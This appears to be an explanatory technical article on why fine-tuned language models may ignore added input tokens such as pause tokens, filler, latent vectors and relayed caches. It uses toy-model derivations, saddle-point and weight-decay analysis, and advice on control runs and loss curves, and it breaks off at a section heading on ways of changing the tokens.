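# When a fine-tuned model ignores added input tokens: causes, loss curves and tests

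## Added tokens and what it means to ignore them

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Many methods of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data, insert extra positions into that sequence, such as a row of dots before the answer, vectors from an image, or internal states from another model. These added tokens are absent from the original task and can hold either vocabulary items or bare vectors. They are meant to improve the model's answers. After training, the model may ignore them, meaning that it gives the same answers whatever they hold, or even without them, while its loss and accuracy look healthy. Researchers then have to work out how to detect the problem and why training led to it.

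### How a model processes a token

A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The layers can also process vectors that don't come from the vocabulary, such as ones that represent an image or another model's activations.

Positions exchange information through attention. In each layer, position $i$ computes a query vector $q_i$, and every position $j$ up to and including $i$ supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values,

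$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}\propto \exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to 1. The formula leaves two easy ways to ignore an added token. Its weight can sit near zero, so that later positions take almost nothing from it. Or it can keep a sizeable weight while its value vector is the same for every example, in which case it contributes only a constant.

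Training lowers the next-token loss, $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The natural logarithm gives the loss in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Fine-tuning often uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave each large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and train only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

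A loss mask excludes chosen positions from the loss. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) inserted a special pause token into the input and masked every position where the next token was a pause, because they wanted a delay and didn't need the model to predict pauses. With this kind of mask, the added tokens have no loss of their own, so the gradient reaches them only through later tokens that attend to them.

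### Information or only computation

Some added tokens tell the model something, and others only give it more room to work. Let $X$ be the original input, $Z$ the added tokens and $Y$ the answer, and let $H(Y\mid X)$ stand for the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach from $X$ alone. The added tokens carry new information if

$$H(Y\mid X,Z)<H(Y\mid X).$$

If $Z$ is the same in every example or can be computed from $X$, the two sides are equal. Any benefit must then come from the extra processing, which can still help because a real model has a limited number of layers and may fall well short of the best possible predictor.

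Pause tokens mainly add computation. The designer appends $M$ copies of one new token, with a learned embedding, to an input of $K$ tokens, so the model has $K+M$ vectors to draw on in each layer before it answers. In the one-billion-parameter model that Goyal and colleagues used, the new embedding had 1,024 numbers, far too few to store much about the task. They said in advance that the model might skip the pauses, or that the pauses might obscure useful signals.

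Filler tokens are similar but consist of ordinary text without meaning, such as dots or a counting sequence. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler between question and answer. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weights model, from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, without any training to use filler. The dots are the same in every example, but the hidden states that the model computes at them differ. When the researchers copied the keys and values at the filler positions of one addition problem into another, the first problem's answer moved from about 96th place to about 11th in the model's ranking of next tokens. The model can therefore store its own results at a meaningless token, and a test that examines only the input at that position would miss this.

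Latent thoughts are vectors or special tokens that stand in for written reasoning. Coconut, the best-known method, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input embedding, in place of a word's. This vector is a function of the input, so it adds no new information in the strict sense, but it lengthens the chain of computation because the result of one pass through the layers becomes the input to another. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) use a reserved vocabulary of abstract tokens instead of vectors. They point out that the embedding of any new vocabulary entry starts out random and meaningless, so at first the model has nothing to exploit.

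Injected activations and image embeddings are the additions that designers hope will give the model information. Injected activations are internal states from another model or another copy of the same model. Often they are its key-value cache, which holds the keys and values computed for text it has processed. Image embeddings come from an encoder that turns a picture into anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand vectors. How useful either is depends on what information the receiving model already has in its input and weights.

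### Four outcomes

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to answer the question "What colour is the car?" and inserts sixteen vectors from a photograph taken in a car park where five colours are equally common. Before fine-tuning, the model spreads its probability evenly over ten colour words, which gives a loss of $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ nats. A model that has learned which five colours occur, but uses no information about the particular car, has a loss of $\ln 5\approx 1.6$. The table uses invented numbers to show the losses of four models that training could produce. Each model is tested with the right photograph, with swapped tokens (from a photograph of another car in the same car park), with blank tokens (one fixed vector, repeated) and with the vectors removed.

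| What matters to the model | Right photograph | Swapped | Blank | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it skips the tokens | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Only their presence (inert delimiter) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Their generic content | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Their example-specific content | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A model that ignores the tokens has learned the five colours from the answers alone. Its loss fell from 2.3 to 1.6 nats during fine-tuning, but a matched control run (the same data, steps and settings, without the photographs) would also have reached 1.6. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports a similar result for vision-language models with latent tokens. Cutting off the latents, swapping them between examples and adding noise to them each changed the score on a visual benchmark by at most about four points, and the largest change was an improvement caused by noise.

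An inert delimiter is an added token that the model treats as a separator, so its content doesn't affect the output. In the car park, the model gives its five-colour guess when any block of vectors follows the question and its ten-colour guess when none does. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate a run of latent vectors between a start marker and an end marker. Replacing the vectors with zeros, noise or a fixed substitute changed average accuracy by at most 0.027. They then removed the vectors but kept both markers, and retested the questions that a model had answered correctly only with its latent tokens. In most settings of two of the three methods, the models still solved 78 to 100% of those questions, so most of the gain came from the markers.

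These two outcomes are easy to confuse. *Do Latent Tokens Think? (2025)* describes Coconut's latent tokens as placeholders because perturbing them has little effect on the model's reasoning. But a perturbed token is still present, so this result is consistent with both a model that skips its latent tokens and one that depends on them as a separator.

Generic content matters when the vectors must come from a car-park photograph but any such photograph will do. The model uses what all the photographs have in common. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a possible case in LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one model pass their key-value caches along a chain. On medical exam questions, setting the cache to zero lowered the receiving copy's accuracy by 14.7 points, while using a cache from a different question lowered it by 0.4, a difference too small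 to tell from zero. The 14.7-point drop probably overstates the value of generic content, because a cache of zeros also does damage of its own. On another task, with four options, zeroing the cache left one model with about 2% correct, where guessing would give 25%.

Without a blank condition, a test can't distinguish the generic outcome from the inert delimiter. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Cache-to-Cache, a method that translates one model's cache into another's. The method added 12.29 points on a test of general knowledge, and accuracy was 0.47 points higher when the message came from an unrelated question. The right message therefore gave no advantage over an unrelated one, but the comparison doesn't show whether the receiver needed a real message at all or benefited only from the trained interface.

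The model uses the photograph as its designer intended only in the last row of the table. It puts 90% on the colour in the picture, for a loss of 0.1, and divides the rest among the other four colours. With a photograph of another car, its average loss is 3.0, which is worse than a blind guess. Wu and colleagues obtained a clear real case with their own method, which sends a weak receiver the states that a strong model forms while it drafts an answer. The receiver scored 78.04% with the right message, 36.40% with a message from another question and 37.45% with no message.

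Results from real models can also fall between the rows. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found that relayed caches raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 15.00 points. Of that gain, 8.33 points remained when the message came from another problem, and 6.67 depended on the message coming from the right one. On easier arithmetic problems, the same model's accuracy fell by 1.00 point overall, because receiving any message at all lowered it by 6.17 points and the right content raised it by 5.17. Comparing only accuracy with and without messages would have wrongly suggested that the model ignored them. The arithmetic test had only 100 problems, but both components were large enough to exclude zero.

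### When ignoring is the right solution

A model that ignores its added tokens has failed only if they contained useful information that it lacked. In the car park example, the photograph can lower the loss by up to 1.6 nats because the question alone leaves five colours possible. If every question were "What colour is the red car?", a model could ignore the photograph and do just as well.

Cheng and colleagues varied whether the receiving copy needed the cache to answer. In one condition, the sending copy was given a small registry of made-up words, freshly generated for each example, and the receiving copy was given only a question about it, so it could not know the answer without the cache. With the right cache, an 8-billion-parameter model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a registry that did not contain the answer, it got between 117 and 126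 right, about what guessing among four options would give. In the other condition, the task was an ordinary benchmark of school mathematics or science questions that the receiver could work on alone. There, results with the right cache and a wrong one were within 2.8 points of each other at three model sizes. The system and the intervention were the same in both conditions, so the small difference on the benchmarks does not indicate a broken channel. The cache had little to add there because the receiver already had the question.

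But a model can also fail to use added tokens that it needs. When the same researchers gave Cache-to-Cache a task in which only the sender had the relevant facts, they detected no transfer specific to the example. Ignoring the tokens was a failure in that task because the receiver needed those facts.

It is harder to say what a model lacks when it ignores tokens that supply only computation. We can't tell from the task alone whether a given model would benefit from more positions, and the benefit varies between models. Brauer and colleagues found that filler gave a third large model, Qwen 3 480B, a small gain on a letter puzzle and none on addition. A model may ignore its pause tokens because it could already do everything useful in a single pass.

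### Shortcuts, plateaus and minima

A shortcut is a way to lower the training loss without doing what the designer intended, such as guessing among the five car-park colours. Shortcuts can also make a model ignore ordinary input. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, showed that fine-tuning on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name of the person or thing in the question and give a generic plausible answer, even when it has the relevant fact stored. A shortcut can also make a model rely too much on a token. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues found that when a single token per prompt correlates with the correct class, adapters such as LoRA make the model rely on that token.

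A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls, whatever the cause. A saddle point is a point with zero gradient from which some direction still leads downhill, like a mountain pass. Gradient descent can leave a saddle point, though slowly. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2015) drew one for a model with only two weights, which are multiplied together. When both weights are zero, changing just one has no effect on the output, but changing both can lower the loss. At a local minimum, every small step raises the loss, so small downhill steps can't lead out of it, even though a better solution may exist elsewhere.

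People who train models often say "local minimum" when they have only seen a plateau. O'Reilly's *Beyond Gradient Descent*, a textbook chapter, says that for many years practitioners blamed all their training troubles on bad local minima. Hardly anyone tries to confirm a local minimum, which would mean showing that the gradient is zero and that the loss rises in every direction, over millions or billions of weights. Experiments with small models also show that plateaus can end. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), a model learned to predict symbols that depend on several earlier ones. Its loss paused at the levels of predictors that use only part of that context, then fell again. The gradient at these partial solutions is close to zero, so the model could in effect ignore useful input for a time without being trapped.

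A loss curve may also flatten for more ordinary reasons. In the LessWrong post *attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens*, an experimenter fine-tuned four models on text in which each token was followed by copies of itself, and got almost no improvement over the original models. Training seemed to have levelled off. The experimenter wondered whether LoRA was too weak, training was too short, or the extra positions were no use. A commenter added that many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which flattens the curve whether or not the model has more to learn.

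## Why training can stop at ignoring the tokens, and how the loss curve shows it

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its current effect on the loss. When fine-tuning begins, the weights that process the ordinary input have a large effect, because the rest of the model already uses their output. The weights that would process an added token may have very little effect, because nothing later in the model uses their output yet. Most of the visible drop in loss can therefore happen before the model starts to use the token. A model with three weights reproduces this delay and is simple enough to solve exactly.

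### A toy model with an ordinary and an added input

The following model is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. Let $x$ be the ordinary input and $z$ the added one, two independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is

$$y=x+c\,z,$$

where $c$ is small, so the added input matters only a little. The model predicts $a\,x+w\,u\,z$. The weight $a$ reads the ordinary input directly, while the added input has to pass through two weights: $u$ encodes it and $w$ reads the encoding. Because $x$ and $z$ are independent, half the mean squared error splits into two parts:

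$$L=\tfrac12(1-a)^2+\tfrac12(c-wu)^2.$$

The best model has $a=1$ and $wu=c$, for a loss of zero. A model that ignores the added input but is otherwise perfect has $a=1$ and $wu=0$, for a loss of $c^2/2$.

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with time $t$ equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In this model it gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=1-a,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=u\,(c-wu),\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=w\,(c-wu).$$

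The speed of $a$ depends only on its own error. Starting from $a=0$, it follows $a=1-e^{-t}$ and covers 63% of the distance to 1 in one unit of time. The speed of $w$ is proportional to $u$, and the speed of $u$ is proportional to $w$, so if both start at a small value $\varepsilon$, each holds the other back. They remain equal, and their product follows an S-shaped curve:

$$wu=\frac{c}{1+\frac{c-\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,e^{-2ct}},\qquad wu=\frac c2\ \text{ at }\ t=\frac{1}{2c}\ln\frac{c-\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

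With $c=0.1$, the product reaches half its final value at $t\approx34.5$ when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and at $t\approx57.6$ when $\varepsilon=0.001$. The table shows the run that starts at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

| Time $t$ | $a$ | $wu$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.0001 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.0003 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0007 | 0.0049 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.0052 | 0.0045 |
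| 34.5 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.0013 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.096 | 0.00001 |

At $t=10$ the loss has fallen by 99% and the curve looks finished, but the model has learned less than 1% of the right weight for $z$. The remaining drop is only 0.005, compared with an initial loss of 0.505, so it would be hard to see on an ordinary plot even if the run were long enough to include it. If the added signal is weaker, with $c$ at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the possible drop is a quarter as large and the wait for it grows from 34.5 to about 62.

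### Why this plateau is a saddle point

At $a=1$ and $w=u=0$, all three derivatives are zero, as in the two-weight example that Goodfellow and colleagues drew. If $w$ and $u$ both rise by a small amount $\delta$, the loss becomes $\tfrac12(c-\delta^2)^2$, which is lower than before. If one rises and the other falls, it becomes $\tfrac12(c+\delta^2)^2$, which is higher. The matrix of second derivatives with respect to $w$ and $u$ confirms this:

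$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-c\\-c&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{with eigenvalues } -c \text{ and } +c.$$

A negative eigenvalue means the surface curves downwards in some direction, so the point is a saddle. Near it, $w$ and $u$ grow exponentially at rate $c$. Each tenfold cut in $\varepsilon$ therefore lengthens the wait by the same amount, $\ln(10)/c\approx23$ units, which is the gap between 34.5 and 57.6. The model eventually leaves the saddle unless $w$ and $u$ start at exactly zero or as exact opposites.

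Similar delays occur in larger networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived the length of the first plateau for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. It depends on the number of layers $r$ that start at the small scale $\varepsilon$ while the others start at ordinary scale:

$$t_{\text{escape}}\sim\begin{cases}1/\Gamma & r=1\\ \ln(1/\varepsilon)/\Gamma & r=2\\ 1/(\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{\,r-2}) & r\ge3\end{cases}$$

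Here $\Gamma$ measures the correlation between input and target. The toy model corresponds to $r=2$, with $c$ in the role of $\Gamma$. The case $r=1$ is relevant to LoRA, which normally starts with one of its two matrices at zero and the other at random values. When the toy model starts at $w=0$ and $u=1$, the product reaches half its final value at about $t=0.7$, with almost no plateau. LoRA's zero matrix alone therefore doesn't explain a long delay, which requires several parts of the path from the added token to the answer to be weak at once.

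Two conditions limit how far this theory applies to added tokens. First, $\Gamma$ must be above zero, so the input must correlate with the target by itself. A token whose meaning depends on the question might not. Second, Rawal and DeWeese found that a network with a single output number learns all the features of its target together during the first escape, in fixed proportions. The toy model learns $z$ late because $z$ has its own slow path, while $x$ has a fast one. If both inputs went through the same small first layer, the delay between them could disappear.

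Staged learning does occur in other architectures, though. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a common account, which includes attention, of networks that learn increasingly complex solutions as training moves from one saddle to the next.

A model may learn the less useful of two inputs first. In *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), a model with two sensor inputs and weights near zero first reached a stationary point where it used only one of them. In the paper's example, learning the other input would have lowered the loss more. In *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022), researchers gave networks two identical copies of one input. Many of the networks still came to rely on one copy and neglect the other, although neither copy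 had an advantage on average. A model may therefore neglect an added token that is just as informative as its ordinary input because it learned to use the ordinary input first.

### When weight decay makes ignoring a true minimum

Many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that pulls them towards zero. With a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2(w^2+u^2)$, the eigenvalues at zero become $\lambda-c$ and $\lambda+c$. Zero stays a saddle as long as $\lambda$ is below $c$, but $w$ and $u$ grow at rate $c-\lambda$ instead of $c$. With $c=0.1$, setting $\lambda=0.01$ cuts the growth rate by one tenth, and $\lambda=0.09$ cuts it by nine tenths.

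A third weight on the path changes the outcome. Let the model predict $a\,x+w\,u\,v\,z$, with the loss

$$L=\tfrac12(1-a)^2+\tfrac12(c-wuv)^2+\tfrac\lambda2(w^2+u^2+v^2).$$

If all three weights equal a small number $\delta$, using $z$ lowers the error by about $c\,\delta^3$, while the penalty rises by $\tfrac32\lambda\,\delta^2$. A cube shrinks faster than a square, so close enough to zero the penalty rises by more than the error falls. The second derivatives at zero are $\lambda$ in each of the three directions and there are no cross terms, so zero is a local minimum for any $\lambda$ above 0.

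With $c=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, ignoring the added input gives a loss of 0.005. Setting each weight to about 0.46 makes the product equal to $c$ and lowers the loss to about 0.0032, all from the penalty. The lowest loss, 0.0030, comes from slightly smaller weights of about 0.42 each, but gradient flow can't reach this solution from small initial weights. Three equal weights shrink to zero if they start below about 0.1 and converge to about 0.42 if they start above it. The loss at the boundary between these two regions is only about 0.00005 higher than the minimum at zero. Above $\lambda\approx0.018$, ignoring the input is the best solution to the penalised problem, so it is no longer a failure of optimisation.

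Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, proved the general version for networks with a single output and no nonlinear activations. With one hidden layer and weight decay, the all-zero solution is either a saddle or the best solution overall. With two or more hidden layers, it is always a local minimum. When the researchers raised the weight decay on ResNet18, an image classifier, its performance fell to that of a trivial model. The whole network collapsed in that experiment, but in the toy model only the path from the added input collapses, so the model still gives good answers and the collapse is much easier to miss. Text autoencoders can fail to use a latent variable in a comparable way, which is called posterior collapse.

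Without weight decay the bad minimum disappears. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) proves that in deep linear networks with squared error, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is also a global one. It also notes that deeper networks have saddle points with no negative curvature, and these can slow training for a long time. With $\lambda=0$, the three-weight toy model has one at zero. Starting from $\varepsilon=0.01$, the product reaches half its final value only at $t\approx980$, compared with 34.5 for two weights. Starting from $\varepsilon=0.001$, the three-weight model takes about ten times as long. In a run of ordinary length, waiting would not be enough to distinguish such a saddle from a minimum.

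Even with weight decay, a run that appears to have converged may not be at a minimum. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) finds that, in networks that start from small weights, the end point is a minimum only if no neuron has dropped to zero. Otherwise it is a saddle, because the unused neurons make possible small weight changes that reduce the penalty without changing the error. The chance that no neuron has dropped to zero falls exponentially with the width of the network.

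The amount of data can also affect whether a model learns to use an added token. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a more complex solution is better only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the solution. Suppose that using an added token lengthens the description of the solution by 100 nats and shortens the description of the data by 0.005 nats per example. Using the token then shortens the total description only beyond 20,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on a partly synthetic benchmark, where networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order that the theory predicted. If the same holds for fine-tuning, a model might ignore a token when trained on a small dataset but learn to use it when trained on a larger one.

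### What the toy model leaves out

These cases leave out attention, which could lengthen or shorten the delay. It could lengthen it because an added token affects the answer through a chain of products, as in the cases with several factors. A query multiplies a key, the resulting weight multiplies a value, and later layers have to use the result. But attention weights sum to 1, so a new position usually gets some share from the start, which could shorten the delay. With even attention over 100 positions, that share is 1%.

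Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Small but consistent gradients then produce steps of normal size, which can shorten a plateau considerably. The benefit shrinks when the consistent part of the gradient is much smaller than the noise from differences between batches. That noise, which is absent from gradient flow, can also push a model off a saddle or over a ridge as low as the one above.

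The largest omission is pretraining. A pretrained model doesn't start near zero, and it may already be able to read some added tokens, such as ordinary words. It may also use its ordinary input so well that little error remains to train a new path. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence for the second effect. The longer a model trained on language alone before images were introduced, the less active its visual pathway became, both during training and afterwards. The paper's explanation is that what the model has already learned from language dominates the joint training. These were pretraining experiments, so the size of the effect in a short fine-tuning run is uncertain.

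### Plateaus in small transformers

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied what changes during a plateau by training transformers from scratch, mainly on a simple task called moving-window sum. The model sees 16 numbers and a separator, then has to copy the first number and give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The main model had one layer and one attention head. It trained with Adam on a fresh batch of 256 sequences at every step, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so memorised data, a falling learning rate and weight decay cannot explain its plateau.

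In moving-window sum, the model soon got the first output right, because that only requires copying one number. Its loss then stayed high before dropping suddenly. This partial solution ignores the other fifteen numbers, although they are ordinary input that the model needs. Other tasks also had partial solutions. When adding numbers with up to four digits, the model learned the final carry first. When reordering a sequence by a given permutation, it learned to output the right items in the wrong order.

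The outputs and hidden states were very uniform during the plateau. Within about 50 steps, some 80% of outputs were the same as the next one. The hidden states at different output positions, apart from the first, reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. Gopalani and Hu found similar behaviour early in the pretraining of real language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

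These signs probably won't help with fine-tuning. A pretrained model that ignores its added tokens can still perform well using its ordinary input, so it writes fluent and varied text.

The attention measurements are more useful. Gopalani and Hu tracked the share of attention, in absolute value, that fell on the positions needed for each output. The share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, including between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly moved. In the toy model, $wu$ likewise grows about sevenfold by $t=10$ with almost no effect on the loss. Measuring attention to the added tokens could therefore reveal progress that the loss doesn't. However, high attention alone wouldn't prove that the model uses them, since an inert delimiter can also attract attention.

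Their interventions suggest that the plateau lasts longer because the model is slow to learn which positions to attend to. When they multiplied attention to the right positions by 10 from the start, the model converged sooner and the peak similarity fell to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 had the opposite effect. They also gave a new model the final embeddings and attention weights of a trained one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. This model showed no marked plateau. The plateau remained when they gave a new model the final feed-forward layers or only the final embeddings. A model also has to learn to attend to a newly inserted position.

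Gopalani and Hu's main experiments used linear attention, which leaves out the exponential in ordinary attention. When they repeated the task with ordinary attention, the plateau was longer. Abrupt learning occurred with both Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent, so Adam doesn't always remove such delays. They did not explain why attention is slow to learn on these tasks. All the plateaus also came from small models starting at random weights, so we can't tell from them how long a pretrained model would take.

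### A smooth average can hide sudden learning

Loss curves from large language models rarely look like this. They fall smoothly, which might suggest that sudden learning is a peculiarity of small tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested this by recording the loss of individual tokens in a fixed validation set throughout pretraining. Their experiments took more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve,

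$$\ell(t)\approx \ell_{\text{after}}+\Delta\left[1-\sigma\big(k(t-\tau)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the drop, $k$ its sharpness and $\tau$ its time. Single tokens mostly stayed at one level, dropped over a short stretch and settled at another. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, and their sum reproduced the smooth average curve. A given token also dropped at a similar time in runs with different random seeds, so the timing depended more on the token than on chance.

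The product $wu$ in the toy model also follows a sigmoid, with sharpness $2c$. Averaging many such models with different values of $c$ would give a smooth curve, even though each model changes suddenly.

The fits alone are limited evidence, because a sigmoid fitted to noisy data always returns some time $\tau$. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths and computed the loss only on the answer token. The average loss fell almost in a straight line, but separate curves for each length showed that the model learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. The loss on a typical answer stayed near 3.1 nats, the level of guessing among 23 possible values, until it dropped.

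Wang and colleagues also measured the shortest context that gave the model 90% of the predictive performance it had with the full context. Loss fell later on tokens that needed longer contexts, and the trend continued beyond 256 tokens. A model may therefore take longer to learn to use added tokens that are far from the answer, although these measurements come from pretraining, and distance may matter less once a model has learned long-range attention. The average loss can therefore look smooth and nearly flat before the loss on tokens that depend on the added input has dropped.

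### Reading the early loss curve

When someone inserts vectors that the model was not trained on, the loss often jumps at once. The new positions take attention away from the ordinary ones, and their unusual values disrupt later layers. Further training corrects these effects, and the loss falls back to the level of the matched control run. It may stay there or drop again later if the model begins to use the vectors' content.

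The table continues the car-park example with invented losses for three runs. In that example, guessing among the five common colours costs 1.6 nats.

| Step | Right photographs | Swapped photographs from the start | No photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

At step 1,000, the run with the right photographs and the matched control run have the same loss, so there is no evidence yet that the photographs help. The photograph run has improved by 1.3 nats and the control by 0.7, but 0.6 nats of the photograph run's improvement repaired damage that the photographs had caused, and the rest came from learning which colours are common. Only the level of the loss relative to the control shows whether the photographs help. The model might be skipping the vectors or treating them as an inert delimiter,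 and the curves so far don't show which.

The late drop in loss is also ambiguous without controls. If the loss in the matched control run drops at the same step, the model has learned something about the task that doesn't involve the added tokens. If the loss drops on the training examples but not on new ones, the model may have memorised answers.

#### A control run with swapped tokens

The matched control run, which has no photographs, has fewer positions than the main run and none of the added vectors, so a difference between the two could come from extra computation or from features that all the photographs share. A second control run, trained on swapped tokens from the start, resolves this because it has the same number of positions and the same kinds of vectors as the main run, but paired with the wrong questions. The gap between the main run and the swapped run measures how much the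 model has gained from the right content, while the gap between the swapped run and the matched control run measures what the extra positions and their generic content contribute.

Training a control model on swapped tokens differs from swapping tokens in a finished model. A model that has learned to use its photographs does badly when given the wrong one, but a model trained on wrong photographs could learn during training to ignore them. The control therefore shows what the same training achieves without useful content in the tokens, while tests on a finished model show what that particular model depends on.

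The swaps need some care:

- Draw the wrong photographs at random, without making sure that their colour differs from the right answer. If the colour always differs, a photograph of a red car rules out red. The model can then guess among four colours and reach a loss of 1.4 instead of 1.6.
- Draw new swaps each time the training data repeats. A fixed wrong photograph works as a label for its example, and the model could use it to memorise the answer.
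- Run at least one control with a second random seed. The ordinary difference between two identical runs shows how small a gap is worth interpreting.

The controls also have to run as long as the main run. Stopping them at the plateau saves computation but leaves nothing to compare with a late drop in the main run's loss.

#### Plotting the positions that should benefit

Averaging the loss over all positions dilutes the effect of an added token. Suppose each answer has 50 tokens and only the colour word depends on the photograph. A drop of 1.5 nats on that word lowers the average by 0.03, which is easy to miss among differences between batches. A separate loss curve for the colour word shows the full 1.5-nat drop.

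These positions are best chosen before training, based on what the added tokens contain. Someone who looks for the largest gaps afterwards will find some by chance, and would need a second set of examples to confirm them. The remaining positions are also worth plotting, because if the main run does better on words unrelated to the photograph, the likely reason is extra computation or a mismatch between the runs.

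### Four causes of a flat curve

If the loss on the relevant positions has settled at the level of both controls, as it may have in the repeated-token experiment, there may be no way to lower it by using the tokens. Alternatively, the learning rate may have fallen too low, or the model may be at a saddle point or in a true local minimum. For each cause, there is a training run that helps identify it.

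| Cause | Run | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to gain | State the tokens' content in plain text instead | The loss stays at the control's level |
| Decayed learning rate | Repeat with the same number of steps at a constant rate | The loss drops within the original number of steps |
| Saddle point | Train for longer at a constant rate, or strengthen the added signal | The loss drops eventually, and sooner with a stronger signal |
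| True local minimum | Start from weights that already use the tokens | The loss stays low, although longer runs from the original start remain flat |

It makes sense to start with the plain-text run, because the other three are pointless if the content can't help. In the car-park example, this run would replace the photograph's vectors with the sentence "The car is red". If the loss falls below 1.6, the information is useful and the model has failed to get it from the vectors. The encoder may have discarded the colour, and training a small classifier to predict the colour from the vectors alone would check this. Neither check works for pause tokens or other additions that supply only computation, because they have no content.

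A decayed learning rate can leave a model at a saddle that it would otherwise have escaped. In the toy model, time $t$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so 5,000 steps at a constant rate of 0.01 reach $t=50$, by which point the loss has dropped. If the rate falls linearly from 0.01 to zero, the same number of steps reaches only $t=25$. The run ends with a loss of 0.0038, most of the hidden 0.005, and the curve is flat because the steps have become tiny. Repeating the run at a constant rate tests for this. Continuing the old run at a higher rate takes less compute, but it also adds steps, so a drop in loss could mean either that the schedule was poor or that the run was too short.

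If the plateau is a saddle, strengthening the signal should make the loss drop earlier. Larger starting weights do this in the toy model, where raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the halfway point from 34.5 to 11. A larger $c$ has a similar effect, and in a real task that could mean adding examples that the model can't answer without the added tokens. Gopalani and Hu's tenfold boost to attention was a change of this kind. Such changes can also move a model out of a shallow minimum, so an earlier drop shows that the model could escape the plateau but doesn't prove that the plateau was a saddle.

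A true minimum is the hardest to establish. One test is to train first on examples whose answers depend entirely on the tokens, so that the weights already use them, and then switch to the real data with the original settings. If the loss stays below the plateau, a better solution exists and the original run failed to find it. If the loss climbs back to the control's level, the settings themselves favour ignoring the tokens, as they do in the three-weight toy model once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.018. A loss that stays low is equally compatible with a saddle, so it is evidence for a minimum only if long runs from the original start stay flat. Repeating a long run without weight decay gives further evidence. In the toy model, removing weight decay turns the minimum back into a saddle, but a run starting at $\varepsilon=0.01$ would still need about 980 units of time to get halfway.

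## Testing whether a trained model uses the added tokens

A control run takes as much compute as the run it controls for. Testing a finished checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the trained weights, takes less. The tester replaces the added tokens, keeps the weights fixed and measures how much the loss on the answer rises. The result depends heavily on the replacement used.

### Six ways to change the tokens

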